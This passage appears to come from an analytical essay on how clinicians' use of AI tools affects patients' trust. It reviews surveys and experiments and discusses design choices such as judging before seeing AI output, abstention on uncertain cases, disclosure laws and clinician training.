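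AI could also damage trust. When one participant had a radiating pain, AI suggested it might be shingles, but the first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second physician confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the examination found nothing wrong. The participant then trusted the first physician less, which may have been unfair, because checking for a more serious cause can be good medicine even when the result is normal.

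Many participants hid their use of AI from their doctors. One feared that the doctor would see it as a sign of distrust and treat the participant differently. Those who did mention it generally said they received fuller explanations, and Ding and Wang infer that patients overestimate how much resistance they would meet. But these patients may have told only the doctors they expected to react well.

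In the survey, people who gave higher ratings to the quality of their AI consultations also trusted physicians more. Each additional point for the AI, on a five-point scale, went with about 0.48 points more trust. Ding and Wang divide this into parts by multiplying the strengths of the links along each path:

- **Confirmation:** 0.69 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10
- **Better understanding:** 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13
- **Neither of these:** 0.25

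The first line means that each additional point for the AI was associated with 0.69 points more agreement between the AI and the physician, as the patient saw it, and that each point of agreement was associated with 0.15 points more trust. The two paths therefore leave slightly more than half of the association unexplained.

Because the survey asked everything at once, these correlations can't show whether better AI consultations increased patients' trust in physicians or whether patients who already trusted their physicians rated the AI more highly. A patient who trusts his physician may notice where the chatbot agrees with her, overlook where it doesn't, and conclude that the chatbot is good. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* provides some evidence for this second explanation. Patients in that study trusted a chatbot more when its answers matched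 their physicians' explanations and less when they conflicted.

Ratings of AI and physicians could also rise together because some people trust most sources of advice, or because some tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Consistent with this, all six of the survey's main measures correlated with one another. Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, education, health or any other possible common cause, and they describe their results as associations.

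The survey was also limited to people who had recently seen a health professional, so it left out anyone whom a chatbot had persuaded to stay away from doctors. It had no comparison group of people who did not use AI. Even if good AI consultations raise trust more than bad ones, the survey can't show whether patients who use AI trust physicians more than they would have without it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to use a chatbot or not before an appointment, and measuring their trust in the physician before and afterwards.

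If AI raises trust by confirming diagnoses, the extra trust is not always well founded. A chatbot that reaches the physician's diagnosis from the symptoms alone gives the patient some new evidence. But if he types in the diagnosis and asks for an explanation, the chatbot may explain it clearly whether or not it is correct. The explanation is valuable because it helps him understand his physician, but it is not a second opinion.

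### Real consultations

In the experiments, participants learned about the AI from a short text that contained little else about the doctor. Even so, Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 15% of respondents from their first experiment and 22% from their second because they could not say correctly how the doctor had used AI, though including them left the main results much the same. A worried patient in a real consultation has more to attend to, including how well the doctor listens, so AI may affect their trust less.

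A patient may also never find out that his clinician used AI. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had used such systems in practice said their patients were unaware of them because the software ran in the background. Some patients don't mind this. One heart patient interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted only to know whether the result was good or bad, and was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". But 28 of the 42 patients in the American discussions thought it important that their care team tell them about every use of AI.

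A doctor who doesn't tell her patient that she uses AI avoids the penalty found in the experiments, but his trust then rests partly on a false picture of how she works, and he might feel deceived if he found out. The experiments can't show how such a discovery would affect trust, because they compared doctors whose AI use participants knew about from the start with doctors who used none or said nothing about it.

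It is hard to tell from these studies whether countries differ. The American experiments found a clear penalty, the German ones found a penalty only for one way of using AI, and the Chinese survey found trust in AI and physicians rising together. But the researchers asked different questions about different uses of AI. The German participants also averaged about 25 years old, while the Americans in the two experiments on doctors who mention AI were in their mid-forties. The results could differ because of the country, the questions, the use of AI or the participants' ages, and only running the same experiment in several countries could separate these causes.

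None of these studies measured patients' trust in their own physicians before and after those physicians began using AI. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* points out that no study in a review of AI-assisted communication with patients measured trust directly. It calls for randomised trials in ordinary care that follow patients over time and record their trust, adherence to treatment and health. For now, the experiments are good evidence that a doctor who advertises AI to strangers will lose a little of their trust, but much weaker evidence about what Brendan would think if Dr Smith started using it.

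## How AI can be designed to support justified trust in clinicians

"Trust-conducive" AI has to give patients better grounds to trust their doctors. A hospital could avoid the loss of trust seen in these experiments by never mentioning AI, but that would not give its patients such grounds.

### A test for trust-conducive AI

An AI tool supports justified trust in clinicians if using it makes them more trustworthy and patients can tell. For that, patients need evidence that would have looked different if the tool had not helped, such as a hospital's published counts of missed melanomas before and after it introduced the software. A poster announcing that the hospital uses advanced AI is not such evidence, because the hospital could put it up however badly the software worked.

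Researchers could test this in simulated consultations by giving some clinicians an accurate tool and others a useless one that looks the same, then telling patients whether each clinician's diagnoses were correct. If trust rose equally in both groups, the cause would be the tool's appearance. If it rose only for clinicians with the accurate tool, patients would be responding to a real improvement in diagnosis.

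There is reasonable evidence that clinicians perform better with AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. After adjustment the gain was 12.3 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23. In the trial of 70 physicians mentioned earlier, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with a customised version of GPT-4, depending on the order in which they used it.

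But GPT-4 alone scored 87% (90% in the abstract), which was not significantly different from the score of the physicians who used it. A patient would have good reason to rely more on a physician who had this tool, but not yet a reason to prefer her diagnosis to the tool's. To give him that reason, she has to contribute something beyond the tool's output, and the main design choices differ in how much they let her contribute.

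### Judging before looking

AI software could require clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing its suggestions, so that agreement between the two would be better evidence that the judgment is right. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had seen the list first, so they may have agreed with the AI because it was right or because it swayed them.

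Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw the results only after recording their own:

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after own reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported a finding that the AI had flagged** | 71% | 65% |
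| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |
| **Accuracy on all findings** | 91% | 90% |

(The middle two rows cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.) Judging first seems to have protected the radiologists from some of the AI's mistakes, but it also kept them from using some of its correct advice, and overall accuracy was about the same. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so changing their minds would often have helped, yet those who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first didn't take longer overall, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

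Other physicians have been much more willing to change their minds. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who judged first improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after consulting the AI, and made them worse in 12. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who judged first then moved strongly towards the AI's answers, while those who used it throughout stayed more independent and were no less accurate. That comparison involved only 11 physicians, and all the trainees were in one group, so the difference may not be due to when the physicians used the AI.

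The form of the advice may matter more than the order. The veterinary radiologists saw a flag and a percentage, which are easy to dismiss. The physicians in Everett's study got a written comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, then had to keep or revise each answer. This explanation is only a guess, because no study compared the two forms directly.

When physicians judge a case first, their answers can also bias the software. Everett's physicians pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. A chatbot that echoes the physician gives her false reassurance, because its answer looks like a second opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates in its title that this influence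 can help or harm. The simplest remedy is to run the software on the case alone, store its answer, and show it to the physician after she has recorded hers.

In Everett's trial, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged the case before seeing it, though total scores did not differ significantly. If better studies confirmed the gap, requiring physicians to judge first would sometimes lead to worse decisions for patients, and a hospital would need a strong reason to do so.

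Training may be a reason to withhold the software's reading at first. Hanhart and Zohar want trainees to record their own reading before they see the software's, and a supervisor to settle disagreements. Their reason is that a trainee with no estimate of her own has nothing to compare the output with. They accept that recording a reading first is impossible when a delay of minutes could decide the outcome.

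According to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, women surveyed in the Netherlands and Italy preferred a radiologist to read a mammogram first and AI second. Software that recorded the time of each reading would give patients evidence, beyond the radiologist's word, that she had followed this order.

### Measuring instead of naming

Software can also measure a mole or highlight part of a scan without naming a disease. In eye care, some tools outline the layers of the retina or detect fluid in it. The physician still has to interpret what she sees, so she keeps practising that skill and can give the patient her own reasons. In the German experiments, patients trusted decisions more when the doctor used AI this way than when the AI suggested a diagnosis alongside the images.

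Radiologists who judge an image before seeing the AI's results can still be swayed by them. Fogliato and colleagues tested a tool that named findings in an image, not diseases, and put a red triangle beside any finding if its confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once reported the finding 20% of the time when confidence was just below that threshold and 48% of the time when it was just above. Among radiologists who judged first, the figure rose less, from 25% to 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle itself probably accounts for much of the jump from 20% to 48%. Showing the percentage without a triangle might sway radiologists less, but the study did not test this.

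Software that is good at diagnosis also wastes information if it withholds its diagnosis. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, the algorithm was right in 160 cases that the clinician got wrong. If it had shown her only measurements, she might still have got many of them wrong.

AI may be more promising as a way to remind physicians of what they have left out. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working alone followed 50.5% of the relevant guideline recommendations. Their plans were seldom unsafe but omitted tests, standard treatments and safety checks. After reviewing the AI's recommendations, the physicians followed 70.0% and made few inappropriate additions. A physician can usually judge a reminder on its merits because she knows what the suggested test is for. However, such systems tend to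 recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at higher cost. A guideline score would not penalize the extra tests unless the guidelines warned against them.

### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

Software can also abstain, which means leaving a case to a clinician when it is unsure. Suppose an algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them fall among the 200 cases it is least certain about. The hospital lets it decide the other 800, where it makes 20 errors, and gives the 200 to a clinician who errs in 8% of them:

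20 + (0.08 × 200) = 20 + 16 = 36

The total falls from 50 errors to 36, and the clinician reads only a fifth of the cases. But this assumes that her 8% error rate holds for the uncertain cases, which may be difficult for her too. If she erred in 15% of them, she would make 30 errors and the gain would disappear. The algorithm's errors also have to be concentrated in the cases it is uncertain about. If they were spread evenly, the 200 uncertain cases would contain only 10 of them, and handing those cases to her would raise the total to 56, with 40 errors from the algorithm and 16 from her.

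Verboom and colleagues tested this design on old mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. Their model estimates the probability of cancer and how certain that estimate is. When the model was certain, its decision to recall or clear the woman stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that the test covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screening rounds. According to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), the rates of recall and cancer detection were comparable to those of standard practice. Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found at screening that this approach would have missed, in a 52-year-old woman.

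These results are encouraging, but the radiologists had read the mammograms years earlier, without knowing which ones the software would find difficult. In practice they would see only the cases the software was uncertain about, and might read them differently. In *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom says "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading, and that the next step should ideally be a prospective trial.

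The hospital also has to decide what to tell the radiologist about the cases it passes on. In the system described in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI abstains on uncertain mammograms, which go to her along with the suspicious ones. She judges them first, without seeing how the AI classified them, so her reading stays independent. A separate "safety net" responds to mammograms that the AI classifies as suspicious with high confidence, and can help catch a cancer she misses.

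Hospitals can also divide cases by the kind of result the software gives. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of sharing liver-cancer screening between software and radiologists. In the best one, radiologists checked the software's reassuring results. This cut their workload by 54.5%, while sensitivity was no worse and specificity was better. Checking reassuring results makes sense when missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

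Abstention may be the best of these designs for accuracy, but it does the least for trust in clinicians. In the invented example, 800 of the 1,000 patients have no clinician to trust and have to trust the hospital instead. Women surveyed in the UK were least supportive of AI when it decided which mammograms needed a radiologist. A hospital could instead have a clinician read every case and use the software's uncertainty to decide which cases get more time or a second reader. This would save less work, but every patient would have a clinician to ask.

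### Checking the output and reporting mistakes

Lebovitz's study of radiologists suggested that a clinician can add little if she has nothing to compare an AI system's output with. Hanhart and Zohar therefore want hospitals to ask, before buying a system, what a clinician can do when she doubts a result. She might need the original image, earlier scans, or a link to the research behind a recommendation.

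*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta and interviews with 11 people about mock alerts. The alerts suggested switching intravenous fluids for infected patients whom an algorithm had identified as likely to benefit. Seven of the 11 preferred recommendations that linked to evidence, and ten preferred alerts that let them opt in to the change.

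A clinician can use a link like this to check that the fluid helped such patients in a study, but not that the algorithm was right to put this patient in that group. To judge that, the clinician would need to see which of the patient's results the algorithm had used. Checking all this takes time, and clinicians have the least time when patients are sickest. That may partly explain why 75% of the clinicians surveyed would trust AI for a stable patient but only 44% would for a critically ill one.

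Darla and colleagues suggest introducing AI first for stable patients, where clinicians trust it most, and extending it gradually. This is sensible if it gives the hospital time to measure the AI's errors while less is at stake. But clinicians' trust is a poor guide to where the AI works, so the hospital should extend its use only where measured error rates are low.

Clinicians also need a way to report the mistakes they find. Hospitals could log every disagreement, add the biopsy result when it arrives, and send the record to the developer. The biopsy result is essential because a developer who treated every disagreement as a correction would teach the algorithm 160 errors in the example of 1,000 cases. Somebody also has to read the reports and tell clinicians what changed, or clinicians will probably stop reporting.

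### What to tell patients

Lawmakers have begun to require clinicians to disclose their use of AI, though a doctor may be tempted to keep quiet about it to protect her patients' trust. California's Assembly Bill 3030, passed in 2024, requires clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

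California's exception lets a clinician's review substitute for telling the patient that AI generated the message. That is reasonable if she reads each message carefully. But if she approves 50 in a row without changing a word, the patient will think he is hearing from his doctor when he is mostly hearing from software. He cannot tell how carefully she reviewed his message, so a message that complies with the law may still leave him with unjustified trust.

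Doctors may face a less stark choice between honesty and trust if they disclose more than the fact that they use AI. A patient who hears only "I use AI" has to rely on his general opinion of AI. The man with the mole would learn more if his doctor said that she had thought the mole suspicious before consulting the software, that the software had also flagged it, and that a biopsy would settle the matter. He could then ask what would have happened if her assessment and the software's had differed.

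Participants in the German experiments wanted this sort of detail. One told Schaffernak and colleagues that trust would be higher if the doctor had explained the AI thoroughly, "especially focusing on the benefits". That focus is risky, because a doctor who mentions only the benefits raises trust by leaving things out. She can check her wording by asking whether it would still reassure the patient if he learned what she had omitted.

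It is unclear how much trust a better explanation would preserve, because the experiments on patients' trust mostly varied what the doctor did with AI, not how she explained the same use of it. Some people will also miss the explanation, since many participants in the German experiments could not say afterwards how the doctor had used AI. A good study would therefore measure patients' understanding as well as their trust in the doctor, because a disclosure that leaves trust high only because nobody understood it achieves little more than saying nothing.

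When accurately disclosing the use of AI lowers a patient's trust, the doctor should not assume that the patient is wrong. The patient may have overestimated how much of the work the doctor did herself. If the patient is underestimating her, the remedy is evidence that she does better with the software, which her hospital can provide only if it has collected it.

### What happens to the time saved

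Some writers expect AI to improve trust mainly by giving clinicians more time. The cardiologist Eric Topol calls restoring the connection and trust between patients and doctors the greatest opportunity that AI offers. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) explains that Topol expects software to relieve doctors of paperwork and to spread diagnostic skill so widely that medical schools can select for emotional intelligence instead. Hatherley argues that AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication. In 2020, he and Robert Sparrow replied to Topol that employers would fill the time saved with more patients.

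The studies of screening show that software can save time, but they don't show who benefits from the time saved. Women being screened seldom meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram, so they would not get more time to talk with a doctor unless the hospital moved staff to clinics where doctors see patients.

Note-taking software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the record, seems closer to what Topol has in mind. Suppose it saves a GP two minutes on each of 30 patients, or an hour a day. Her practice could give every patient two more minutes or book four more 15-minute appointments. Sparrow and Hatherley's prediction is plausible wherever income depends on the number of visits. But the extra appointments are useful too. Someone who has waited six weeks to have a mole examined may need an appointment more than Brendan needs a longer talk with Dr Smith.

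The time saved may also be less than it appears. Hanhart and Zohar warn that such software can omit or invent clinically important details, so doctors have to read each draft carefully. To settle the dispute between Topol and his critics, a trial would have to measure how long doctors spend writing and checking notes, how many patients they see, how long they spend with each, and whether patients trust them more.

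Managers who want the time saved by the software to go to patients will have to decide this before they buy it, for example by setting a minimum appointment length.

### Training and institutions

Hanhart and Zohar argue that clinicians need three new competences, each of which an examiner could test:

- **Calibrated reliance** is judging how far to rely on an output for a particular patient. A trainee should be able to say which population the developer validated the system on and whether her patient belongs to it.
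- **Awareness of distributed epistemic labour** is knowing which parts of a diagnosis came from people and which from software. A trainee should be able to identify the last point at which somebody made an independent judgment.
- **Vigilance towards confidence-masked uncertainty** is remembering that a system can be confident and wrong. A trainee should be able to take a case in which the software agreed with her and explain what the agreement did and did not establish.

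Their example of calibrated reliance is a 58-year-old with diabetes cleared by the retinal screening system IDx-DR. In its main trial, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, but the researchers had recruited extra people who were likely to have the disease. How reassuring a negative result is depends on how common the disease is in the trainee's clinic. If 10% of patients there have it, about 1.5% of those the system clears will have it, compared with about 5.7% if 30% of patients have it. The image in the example is also close to the lowest quality on which the developer validated the system, which is another reason for caution.

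This is ordinary knowledge that a medical school can teach and test. Hanhart and Zohar compare it to pharmacology, since a doctor who prescribes a drug must know when it is harmful but doesn't need to know how to manufacture it. They concede that general training in avoiding bias has not made doctors more accurate, but they expect specific knowledge to do better. Doctors do benefit from a structured exercise in which they list the features of a case that support or contradict a diagnosis, which is one reason for hope. But Hanhart and Zohar report no trial of the three competences, and in the trial described earlier, bad AI advice misled physicians who had already completed 20 hours of training in AI. Medical schools should have to show that graduates of such a course catch more errors, not only that they can pass a test about the software.

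Even an effective course would help little in a hospital that gives clinicians no time to question an AI's output and nothing to check it against. Hanhart and Zohar therefore treat reforming training and hospital management as a single task. This seems right, and it means that a patient's trust in his clinician depends partly on decisions about training and management made by people he will never meet.

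Klincewicz, in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worries that if software takes over much of the doctor's role, trust in medicine as a whole will come to resemble trust in science, which failed replications and misinformation have already damaged. People trust scientists mainly as reliable sources of facts, he argues, but they also expect doctors to care about them. That expectation protects medicine when things go wrong, because a patient who believes that his doctor cares can accept that nothing more could be done.

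He suggests two compatible remedies. Medicine could protect the relationship between patients and doctors by scrutinising or rejecting technology that replaces the doctor's expertise or the patient's part in decisions. It could also strengthen its institutions, as scientists have tried to do by registering their methods before collecting data. A hospital could similarly publish in advance how many missed cancers would lead it to withdraw an algorithm.

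Klincewicz leaves open whether an institution should be able to block life-saving technology because it might weaken trust. Doing so seems hard to justify in general. Trust in medicine is valuable largely because it leads people to accept care that helps them, so rejecting better care to preserve trust would defeat that purpose. Institutions have a stronger case for blocking a tool when nobody has shown that it helps, or when patients cannot challenge its results.

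For this reason Klincewicz favours a right to contest medical decisions, which would let patients demand an adequate explanation of any decision about them. Even if the software is a black box, the hospital could tell the man with the mole how often it is wrong about moles like his, whether his physician judged the photograph before she saw the software's label, and who can arrange a second opinion.
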